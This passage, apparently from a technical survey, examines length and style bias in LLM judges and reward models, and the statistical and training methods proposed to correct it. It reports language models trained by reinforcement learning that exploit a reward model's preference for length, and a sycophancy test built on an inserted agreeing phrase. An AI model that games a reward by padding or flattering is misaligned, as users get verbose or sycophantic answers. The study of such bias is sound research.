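The method may succeed on the moderate pairs largely because the records fit the test. The pairs differ in whether a supporting step is missing, and the record has a field for missing support. The model that fills in this field finds the flaw before the judge sees anything. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot separate the benefit of hiding the presentation from the benefit of this extra inspection. A fairer test would give an ordinary judge the same checklist and leave the citations visible.

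The choice of fields also determines which qualities the judge can assess. An earlier version of the records kept only what mattered for correctness, so it could lose differences in how well answers support their claims. The final version keeps those differences but omits the sources, so an answer that cites a court ruling and one that cites an anonymous blog post could produce identical records. This is acceptable if the score is meant to measure correctness, but a serious loss if readers need to check the answer. The records also don't show how clearly an answer is organised, and they would leave little to judge in a condolence letter or a joke.

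Rewriting answers as ordinary prose avoids fixed fields, but a language model has its own stylistic habits. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models edited 300 personal narratives. When asked only to rewrite the narratives, the models shifted 13 markers of writing style by an average of 1.16 standard deviations, about as much as when asked to improve them (1.11). Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the shift to 0.76. Such a rewriter would give both answers its own style. It might also damage an answer in an unfamiliar style more than one that already resembled its own writing, and a judge that saw only the rewrites could not detect the damage.

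Rewriting competing answers in the same style can reduce self-preference, the tendency of judges to favour their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested this by using DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both models' answers. With an "attractive" style, measured self-preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for the 70B version. With a humorous style, it fell from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Some self-preference remained after every rewrite, possibly because models also favour the kind of content they would have written themselves.

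## When comparisons can separate quality from style

A regression can correct for length only if the verdicts contain enough information to distinguish a preference for style from a preference for quality. In one common kind of evaluation, they contain none. Suppose a developer has 30 draft answers, asks an LLM judge to compare them in pairs, and wants to keep the best five. The natural correction is to give every answer its own quality and add a term for style. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that no number of comparisons can then separate the two. The model is:

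$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(q_a - q_b + \gamma(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

q is an answer's quality and x is its one fixed style value, for example 0 if the answer is terse and 1 if it is elaborate. As before, γ is the style coefficient. The last term, κ, is the judge's preference for the answer shown first.

For the proof, choose any number δ. Add δx to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from the style coefficient. Apart from κ, which does not change, the log-odds become:

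$$(q_a + \delta x_a) - (q_b + \delta x_b) + (\gamma - \delta)(x_a - x_b) = q_a - q_b + \gamma(x_a - x_b)$$

The δ terms cancel, so every predicted vote is the same as before, and no set of verdicts can distinguish the two versions. The comparisons determine only the sum q + γx, up to a constant that is the same for all answers. Xu and colleagues call this sum apparent quality. The comparisons also determine κ if the judge sees pairs in both orders.

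For example, take three answers of increasing length, with style values of 0, 1 and 2. After a huge number of comparisons, B beats A 62% of the time, C beats A 69% of the time, and C beats B 57% of the time. The apparent qualities are then 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Each row of this table predicts exactly those win rates:

| Style coefficient | Quality of A (short) | Quality of B (medium) | Quality of C (long) | Best answer |
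|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | C |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | B |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.8 | A |

Any of the three answers could be the best, depending on how much the judge likes length, and the votes say nothing about that.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on verdicts from four open models. They fixed γ at values up to one unit above or below its estimate, refitted the other parameters, and measured the change in log-likelihood. (A difference of 1 nat means the verdicts are about 2.7 times as probable under one fit as under the other.) The change was 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools of answers, even though the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

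### How a prior chooses the split

Software for fitting such a model still prints a style coefficient, because analysts usually add a Bayesian prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. Xu and colleagues use bell-shaped priors centred on zero for both quality and the style coefficient. Once the votes have settled the apparent qualities φ of N answers, the estimate is:

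$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\lambda N\,\text{Cov}(\varphi, x)}{\lambda N\,\text{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2}$$

λ sets how strongly the prior pulls the qualities towards zero, and 1/τ² does the same for the style coefficient. The covariance in the numerator measures how far apparent quality rises with style. The prior therefore attributes to bias whatever part of apparent quality goes along with style, as if true quality were unrelated to style.

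With the settings that Xu and colleagues normally use (λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1), the coefficient in the three-answer example is 0.38 and B is the best answer. Raising 1/τ² to 2 with the same votes lowers the coefficient to 0.20 and makes C the best. Learning the strength of the prior from the data does not help, because every split between quality and style fits the data equally well.

Statisticians knew about this problem before anyone studied it in LLM judges. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) requires the quality left over after adjustment to be uncorrelated with the measured features. In the example, this rule gives a coefficient of exactly 0.4. The rule is a clear convention for dividing a score into two parts, but it does not measure how much the judge favors length.

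Residualization makes the same assumption, which explains why it did as well as the Bayesian model when Xu and colleagues tried both on five biased judges. With either method, the judges' rankings recovered 85% of the best answers on average.

### One strength for each model

An arena's regression gives each model a single strength, but the length of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt. The proof that quality and style cannot be separated therefore fails. Offsetting a change in the style coefficient would take a larger change in strength for a 600-word answer than for a 200-word one, and the regression uses the same strength for both.

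Dong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, worked out exactly when votes determine both the strengths and the coefficients in such models. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) similarly requires that no column of the regression, whether for a competitor or a feature, be a weighted sum of the others. A feature that is constant for each competitor violates this condition. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, calls such features static and notes that the strengths can absorb them. If every model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, a regression on plain length differences would be as uninformative for an arena as it is for the 30 drafts.

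Arena votes can therefore determine a style coefficient, but it measures bias only if a model's longer answers are not also its better ones. This is an inference from comparing the two designs, since Xu and colleagues analyse only the design that gives each answer its own quality. If the longer answers are better, the coefficient includes credit for completeness, as in the earlier example where a true effect of 0.3 produced an estimate of 0.5. The much larger length coefficient among short answers in Compar:IA suggests that this happens in practice. Giving every arena answer its own quality would remove the need to assume that a model's longer answers are no better, but would again make the style coefficient impossible to estimate.

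In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, with one ability score for each language model and terms for answer length, position and favouritism towards models from the judge's own company. The length coefficient was 0.163 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268), so one standard deviation of extra length goes with about 18% higher odds of winning. Their statistical model doesn't measure the content of individual answers, so the coefficient could equally reflect longer answers being more complete. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that GPT-4 prefers longer answers "irrespective of content quality". They acknowledge that someone still has to check whether the corrected abilities track what the benchmark is meant to measure.

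The estimate of favouritism, 0.411, may have a more basic problem. A model's maker is a static feature, meaning that it is the same for every response the model gives. If GPT-4 is the only judge, we cannot tell from its verdicts whether it favours OpenAI's models or whether those models are better, and the penalty used in fitting determines how much is attributed to each. Separating the two would require judges from several companies.

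### When correction helps and when it hurts

A correction based on a prior works well when its assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built a test that met this condition. Each pool contained 30 answers to a request for an overview of the Moon, and each answer had six statements drawn from a list of true and false ones. Quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, and five answers in each pool were entirely correct. The researchers also added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause after each statement in about half of the answers, chosen so that having these clauses was almost unrelated to quality.

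Fifteen judges compared the answers. The table shows the share of the five correct answers that ended up in each judge's top five, for nine of the judges:

| Judge | Pools | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
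| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five cheap judges at the top. Of these, only Llama and Qwen judged enough pools for individual significance tests, and both gains were significant. GPT-5.1, Opus and five other judges that were newer or more expensive had perfect recall without correction.

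A judge with perfect recall can still have style preferences. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured expanded answers with no new facts, yet it ranked the five correct answers perfectly here, in a single pool. Its preference was apparently too weak to outweigh a false statement. The test may miss preferences that would matter between two answers of nearly equal quality.

Correction also does harm when there is no bias to correct. With a simulated unbiased judge, correction lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79 because the model still attributed some chance variation in quality to style.

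Results on existing datasets are mixed:

| Dataset | Source of the right answer | What the correction relied on | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Neighbor | Human labels | Those labels | Agreement | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar Manual | Human labels | Those labels | Agreement | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar Natural | Human labels | Those labels | Agreement | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval | Human ratings | Prior | Top-k recall | 0.52 | 0.43 |
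| Nectar | GPT-4's ranking | Prior | Top-k recall | 0.58 | 0.52 |

LLMBar tests whether judges can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. In its Neighbor and Manual subsets, the worse answer is designed to look attractive on the surface. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40% of the Neighbor pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. In the Natural subset, it chose the longer answer in 55% of pairs and the longer answer was better in 56%, so there was little length bias to correct.

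The LLMBar correction is a logistic regression that predicts the human label from the judge's score and the differences in length and formatting. Xu and colleagues tested it on held-out pairs, but it still learned how much to discount length from human labels. Votes alone could not have provided that information. The improvement on Neighbor is also less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the shorter answer would be right about 87% of the time there. The regression could therefore reach 0.86 by learning that rule and largely ignoring the judge. The rule would fail wherever the longer answer is usually better.

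SummEval contains machine-written summaries of news articles. People rated longer summaries higher, so treating length as bias removed some of the quality they had recognised. Nectar has seven answers to each prompt, and the method is scored on how many of the best two it finds. The Nectar result is weaker evidence that the correction does harm, because GPT-4's ranking determines which answers count as best, and GPT-4 ranks detailed answers higher. The correction may have moved the results away from GPT-4's ranking without making them worse for readers.

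In simulations, the benefit of correction fell steadily as the correlation between quality and style rose, until correction did more harm than good. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 for a judge with a weak preference for style (a true coefficient of 0.5) to 0.60 for one with a strong preference (a coefficient of 3), since removing a large bias can be worth some lost quality. This threshold was also lower in small pools. An analyst can't just compare a new dataset with these figures, because calculating the correlation requires knowing the quality of the answers.

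### Showing the same content twice

Paired rendering supplies the missing information. Instead of giving every answer its own quality, the analyst presents each piece of content in two ways and gives both versions the same quality. When the judge compares the two versions, quality cancels out:

$$\text{log-odds} = \gamma(x_{\text{elaborate}} - x_{\text{terse}}) + \kappa$$

Showing the pair in both orders separates γ from κ. In the three-answer example, the developer could write a short version of B with the same content. If the original beats the short version 60% of the time, averaged over both orders, the style coefficient is about 0.4. That leaves only the middle row of the table, where B is the best answer.

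Xu and colleagues tested this with terse and elaborate versions of the same statements about the Moon. They analysed the same verdicts twice, first giving every version its own quality and then giving both versions a shared one:

| Pieces of content | Evidence with separate qualities (nats) | Evidence with shared qualities (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 75.3 |
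| 40 | 0.0 | 172.7 |

Within one unit of the estimate, the best value of γ has a log-likelihood 172.7 nats higher than the worst, which rules out the worst value. Collecting more comparisons now adds evidence about γ, which it did not do before.

Priors can still distort the estimate, but the analyst can control this. With 40 pieces of content, a weak prior on quality (λ = 0.2) moved the estimate by an average of 0.09 from the one made without a prior, while the usual setting of λ = 1 moved it by 0.30. Analysts who pair their answers should therefore use a weak prior on quality, or none.

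Because both columns use the same verdicts, the extra information comes from the assumption that the two versions are equally good. This assumption is safe when the versions differ only by an empty clause, but less safe when someone shortens an answer and drops a useful example, or adds headings that make a long answer easier to use. The coefficient would then include a reward for real quality. The safest features to test are those an editor can change without touching the content, such as bold text or emoji. An auditor can apply the same design to a reward model, for instance by having it score two versions of a program that behave identically.

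### Deciding with anchor labels

Sometimes the answers already exist and no one can rewrite them without changing their content. For such cases, Xu and colleagues suggest collecting anchor labels from people or a stronger judge. The analyst ranks the answers with and without the style correction, and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchor labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. The test checks whether a given correction helps for one judge, one feature and one kind of task, but does not estimate the style coefficient.

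They repeated the test 6,000 times for each number of labels, drawing 100 sets of labels from each of 60 pools. Correction should be on when elaboration is empty, and off when it is a real sign of quality:

| Anchor labels | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction on when it should be | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Wrong decisions to switch it on | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the share of pools with such an error | 11.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

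The upper bounds are for 95% confidence. They stay at 6.0% because the 100 sets of labels from each pool are not independent, so the absence of errors in 6,000 decisions counts only as no errors in 60 pools. The test is cautious and, even with 40 labels, misses about two fifths of the cases where correction would help. Average recall in those pools was 0.76 with the test, compared with 0.85 if correction is always on.

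Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14 at July 2026 prices, ten times the $0.014 cost of comparing one pool with GPT-4o-mini. The labels are bought only once, so if they are used for 100 similar pools, the total is about $0.015 a pool. Xu and colleagues compare this with GPT-5.1, which cost $0.28 a pool and reached a recall of 0.93, against 0.89 for the corrected GPT-4o-mini.

That comparison makes the cheap judge look better than it is. It assumes that the test switches correction on, and it uses GPT-4o-mini's best recall, 0.89, which came from about 200 chosen comparisons. With all 870 comparisons, recall was 0.76. The saving also depends on the relation between style and quality staying the same across the 100 pools. If later prompts call for more detailed answers, the developer needs new labels.

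The labels must also come from a source that does not share the judge's bias. A stronger model that favors elaboration would agree with the uncorrected ranking, and the test result would lead to omitting the correction. A few careful human labels may therefore be more useful than many from another model.

### Inferring a shared confounder from many judges

A panel of judges provides information that a single judge cannot, because style affects some judges' scores more than others'. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to look for hidden influences on the scores given by 11 to 20 small and medium-sized language models. Averaging the scores cancels independent errors but leaves any preference that all the judges share. CARE tries to separate that preference from quality without measuring length or any other feature.

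The simpler version, CARE-SVD, works in three steps:

1. It calculates how closely each pair of judges' scores move together after adjusting for all the other judges.
2. It splits this pattern into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as confounders, then gives more weight to judges whose scores follow the quality factor.

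The split in the second step is ambiguous in much the same way as before, because mixtures of quality and style can explain the scores as well as the two separate factors do. CARE-SVD resolves this by assuming that the hidden factors are independent and that the judges' sensitivities to them form non-overlapping (orthogonal) patterns, as happens, for example, when each judge responds to only one factor. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real data rarely fit these assumptions exactly, and prove that small departures cause only small errors.

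The assumption in the third step is the most worrying. If every judge likes long answers, length could be the strongest shared factor, and CARE-SVD would then reward the judges with the strongest preference for length. In a simulation where most of the scores' shared variation came from a confounder, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance.

The other version, CARE-Tensor, handles that case better. It divides the judges into three groups and uses how all three groups' scores vary together to estimate the average scores for four kinds of answer: good or bad, with or without the confounder. It allows good answers to have the confounder more often than bad ones, but it requires the three groups' scores to be independent once quality and the confounder are known, and the four kinds of answer to produce sufficiently distinct scores. It stayed accurate in the difficult simulation, but there it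 was given the correct groups and used a few labels to work out which kinds of answer were good.

CARE-SVD predicted human and other reference ratings better than the alternatives on all six real datasets of numerical scores. The largest reported reduction in error was 26.8%, compared with a majority vote, on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. Compared with a simple average of the judges, the reduction on that dataset was about 9%.

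Results on choices and classifications depend more on the version. These are three of the six datasets, with accuracy as the measure:

| Dataset | Average of judges | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.634 | 0.543 | 0.695 |
| Choices between summaries | 0.683 | 0.695 | 0.814 |

CARE-SVD did much worse than averaging on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of choices between answers. As with AlpacaEval's agreement with the arena, better prediction of human choices doesn't prove that CARE has removed the influence of style.

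Tests that changed only presentation give more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues compared scores for answers with and without added emoji or decorative formatting. The mean change was 0.51 points on a ten-point scale when the judges' scores were averaged, and 0.38 with CARE-SVD. For fake citations, the changes were 0.33 and 0.23. CARE-SVD therefore reduced the influence of these additions by roughly a quarter to a third compared with averaging.

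Another test of CARE-SVD included an artificial judge that responded to length. The method correctly placed this judge mainly on a separate factor from the one that the human raters followed. The small language model Gemma 3 1B also scored highly on the artificial judge's factor, which suggests that its ratings depended heavily on length.

CARE can infer quality without labels, but Zhao and colleagues used labels for 15% of each dataset to choose its settings. A developer with that many trusted labels could also use them as anchor labels to check whether the strongest factor is quality before relying on the new scores.

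## Controlling presentation while a reward model is trained

The corrections described so far adjust verdicts a judge has already given. Developers training a reward model can act earlier, by changing the preference data or the training loss so that the model does not learn to reward presentation. They have a strong reason to, because a modest preference for length in the reward model can become a large one in the language model trained on its scores.

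### How a reward model learns to reward length

For each pair of answers, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

where y<sub>c</sub> is the chosen answer and y<sub>r</sub> the rejected one. A pair affects the model in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. Suppose the score includes a term γℓ, where ℓ is the answer's length. Each training step then changes γ in proportion to (1 − σ(Δ))(ℓ<sub>c</sub> − ℓ<sub>r</sub>), so pairs with a longer chosen answer raise γ and pairs with a shorter one lower it. If the chosen answer is one unit longer in 60% of pairs and one unit shorter in the rest, and the model can detect nothing but length, γ settles where σ(γ) = 0.6, at about 0.41. The loss is the same whether annotators liked the length itself or the content that came with it.

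*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of length in three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers compared by people), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with machine-made preferences). The chosen answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. These imbalances are mild, but when the trained reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

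A correlation can be high even when γ is small, if little else affects the score. The training records support this explanation. The reward models' predictions stayed near 50% on most training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

Singhal and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train language models against these reward models. The average WebGPT answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the improvement in reward remained for WebGPT, 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack. They also replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the real reward model. Language models acting as annotators judged these comparisons, and they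 may favour length too. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, so the length reward must have changed something else about the answers.

### Three styles of right and wrong

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs doesn't show whether it recognises quality, because length predicts the choice there as well. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a test that separates the two. For each of roughly 1,300 prompts there is a right answer and a wrong one, and each comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons:

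| Right answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The normal score is accuracy on pairs with matched style, so it measures whether the reward model detects a difference in content. The gap between the easy and hard scores measures how much style affects its scoring. Quality means correctness or, for safety prompts, refusing harmful requests and answering those that only sound harmful.

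Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write most of the right and wrong answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model. They planted factual errors in the wrong chat answers and had people check them. They checked code and mathematics answers against tests and known solutions. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown and summarised the answers to make the plainer versions. The summaries of wrong chat answers average 40 tokens, a tenth of the length of the detailed versions, and some may have lost the planted error.

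These are four of the reward models they tested, with accuracy in per cent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork had the best average of nearly 40 models, but when the wrong answer was longer or better formatted, it scored that answer higher than the right one more than half the time. The hard score is a poor measure on its own because a preference for plain answers can raise it. SOLAR's high hard score probably reflects such a preference, since SOLAR did better when the right answer was plainer. A control that taught a reward model to dislike length would also raise the hard score.

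RM-Bench cannot detect every kind of over-adjustment. It never tests whether a reward model scores a more detailed correct answer above a less detailed one, so a model could stop rewarding useful detail and still get its usual score.

### Balanced data and length penalties

The controls from 2023 and 2024 mostly target length, which the developer has to name in advance. The simplest is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference in length and dropped pairs until longer and shorter chosen answers were equally common at each size of difference. As an alternative they tried random pairing, which adds pairs in which a real answer to the prompt beats an answer to some other prompt. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, with the correlation between score and length in brackets:

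| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70.0% (0.55) | 80.0% (0.67) |
| Length-balanced | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| With random pairing | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80.0% (0.43) |

Balancing removed the correlation in two datasets and lowered accuracy in all three. Some loss is expected if the held-out pairs kept their original imbalance, because a model that ignores length loses a useful cue. But the WebGPT model's accuracy fell nearly to chance, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. These accuracies weren't measured on pairs matched for style, so they can't show how much balancing reduced the models' ability to recognize quality.

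In RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation between length and score, leaving it at 0.62. After balancing, length no longer predicts which answer was preferred, but a model that learns to reward detail will still give longer answers higher scores. The remaining correlation could therefore be a bias that balancing missed or a fair reward for content.

Random pairing roughly halved the correlation with length on WebGPT without hurting accuracy, even though the method does not use length. A plausible reason is that the model has to judge whether an answer fits the prompt, which gives it a signal other than length to learn from.

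A length penalty leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during reinforcement learning:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{N}\right)s$$

N is the maximum length the developer wants for an answer, and s is a running average of the standard deviation of the rewards. With N = 200 and s = 1, an answer of 100 tokens gains 0.5 and one of 300 tokens loses 0.5, whether or not the extra words are necessary. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, it shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the ordinary model's answers only 44% of the time.

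Balancing gave the best result of any control, though only on Stack. The model trained with balancing on Stack wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the ordinary model, and won 57% of comparisons between the two. No control worked on all three datasets.

### Giving length its own place in the model

Another approach lets part of the reward model learn length and then throws that part away. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two networks together as a product of experts, a technique that multiplies the outputs of several models:

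$$\hat r(x,y) = \text{Softmax}\big(\log r_\phi(x,y) + \log r_\psi(x,y)\big)$$

The main expert, r<sub>φ</sub>, has 7 billion parameters. The small expert, r<sub>ψ</sub>, has 560 million, uses a higher learning rate, and is trained on text with random noise added, so it should learn crude patterns such as length but miss the meaning. When the small expert already predicts a choice, the main expert has little left to learn from that pair. Shen and colleagues discard the small expert before reinforcement learning.

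With this method, the developer doesn't have to measure length but has to trust that the small expert learns only length, which is doubtful. In the experiments with BLOOMZ models, the small expert, meant to capture bias, was 66.7% accurate, against 67.5% for the main one. Always choosing the longer answer was at most 63.1% accurate on Singhal and colleagues' datasets, so the small expert, which is discarded, had probably learned something about quality as well.

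The main expert was slightly more accurate than an ordinary reward model (66.9%), and the correlation between its scores and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30. Human annotators gave the language model trained with it a win rate of 57.5% against one trained the ordinary way, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made the separation explicit. Their reward model has one body and two output layers, or heads, one for quality (r<sup>Q</sup>) and one for length (r<sup>L</sup>). The sum of the two heads has to predict the annotators' choices, and two further terms pull the heads apart:

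$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big(\Delta^Q + \Delta^L\big) + \lambda_L\Big(|\rho(r^Q, \ell)| - \rho(r^L, \ell)\Big) + \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^\top|$$

Δ<sup>Q</sup> and Δ<sup>L</sup> are the differences in score between the chosen and rejected answers under the quality head and the length head, and ρ is the correlation across a batch. The middle term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. The full loss applies this term to chosen and rejected answers separately. The last term makes the heads' weights W orthogonal, so that they use different directions in the model's internal representation. Reinforcement learning uses only the quality head.

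On a test set where the chosen answer was longer in 66% of pairs, the correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy slipped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Splitting the pairs gives a less tidy picture:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when the rejected answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

A gap of 37 points remains after the correlation with length is removed. ODIN computes this correlation across answers to different prompts, so the quality head can show no overall correlation and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Alternatively, pairs with a longer chosen answer may be easier to judge. A matched-length test would help decide between these explanations.

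Like the priors of Xu and colleagues, ODIN's training target assumes that quality and length are unrelated, and it carries the same risk of over-adjustment.

Even when a reward model has separate outputs, its quality output may not measure quality. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong answers only on safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

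### A length term in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities as the reward, which is β ln(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under the starting model, and β controls how far training may move from it. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length penalty to this method. Subtracting αℓ from the reward that the model is meant to maximise changes the loss to:

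$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \alpha(\ell_c - \ell_r)\right)$$

The extra term discourages length, even though it has a plus sign. When the chosen answer is longer, the term already explains the choice, so the model learns less from the pair. If α is 0.01 and the answers differ by 100 tokens, a pair's weight at the start of training is 0.27 when the chosen answer is longer and 0.73 when it is shorter. Without the term, the weight would be 0.5 in both cases.

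When two answers are the same length, the term is zero, so the pair affects the loss as it did before. However, the developer has to choose α, and the same value applies to every prompt, as in style control. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changed how the method computes an answer's probability, and reported answers 10% to 40% shorter with better performance.

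### Counterfactual pairs

By 2025, researchers were trying to control presentation without listing every feature in advance. Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, approached the problem from the side of quality. Their framework, Crome, first identifies the attributes that should matter for a task, which might include factual accuracy. A language model then writes two kinds of extra training pair:

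- **Causal pairs** improve or worsen one of those attributes, and the reward model has to prefer the better version.
- **Neutral pairs** vary other features while the attributes stay constant or are irrelevant, for instance because neither answer has anything to do with the prompt. The reward model has to score both answers alike.

A usual loss for such a tie is −½ ln σ(Δ) − ½ ln σ(−Δ), which is smallest when the two responses receive equal rewards (Δ = 0). Neutral pairs with constant content use paired rendering as training data, so they also assume that rewriting leaves quality unchanged. If the list of attributes omits a real aspect of quality, the model may learn to ignore it.

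*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) notes that Srivastava and colleagues did not test Crome on RM-Bench, so there is no normal score to compare with other methods. The paper also cites a proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simplified model, adding ties of this kind reduces reliance on spurious features without harming what the model learns about quality.

### Learned representations with guarantees

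Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues remove the unwanted information before the text reaches the reward model (*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, 2025). They assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and answer. Some of these factors depend on a measured spurious feature S, such as length, and the rest are independent of it. They prove in their first theorem that the independent factors can be recovered from the data, up to a reversible transformation, if changes in S sufficiently alter the distribution of the factors that depend on it.

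The practical method, CARD, trains an encoder to compress each text into two groups of numbers from which a decoder can reconstruct it. An extra penalty makes the first group statistically independent of S, and the reward model takes only that group as input.

Under its assumptions, the theorem guarantees independence from S, but it does not guarantee quality or prevent over-adjustment. For example, if S is length and complete answers tend to be longer, completeness depends on S and the method discards it by design.

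A second theorem does not need S and instead uses differences between annotators. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden factors, that every annotator values all the genuine factors, and that no spurious factor appeals to every annotator. Under these assumptions, the genuine factors are the ones all annotators share. The last assumption is hard to accept for length. If every annotator likes long answers, this approach counts length as quality, much as CARE does with a bias that all its judges share.

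Ng and colleagues mainly tested CARD on sycophancy and irrelevant concepts. In the sycophancy test, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into training answers so that it usually appeared in the correct one, then varied that association at test time. CARD's worst-case accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model built on the same small language model, BERT. Its performance also stayed within 0.05 of a reward model trained without the inserted phrase, which is some evidence that it kept the useful information. But an inserted phrase carries no content, so it is much easier to separate from quality than length is.

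### Reweighting training pairs by their effect

Wang and colleagues start from the behaviour they want and work back to the data. Their method, patterning, needs a benchmark that shows the bias, and they use RM-Bench. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model.
2. Sample many slightly altered copies of it that still fit the training data well.
3. For each training pair, calculate how its loss varies with the losses on the easy, normal and hard comparisons across the copies.
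4. Give each pair a new weight and train again from the start.

The quantity in the third step is called a susceptibility:

$$\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

φ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on benchmark group i, ℓ<sub>j</sub> is here the loss on training pair j, and L is the average training loss. If copies that fit pair j unusually well also do well on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should lower the hard loss. The new weights are:

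$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

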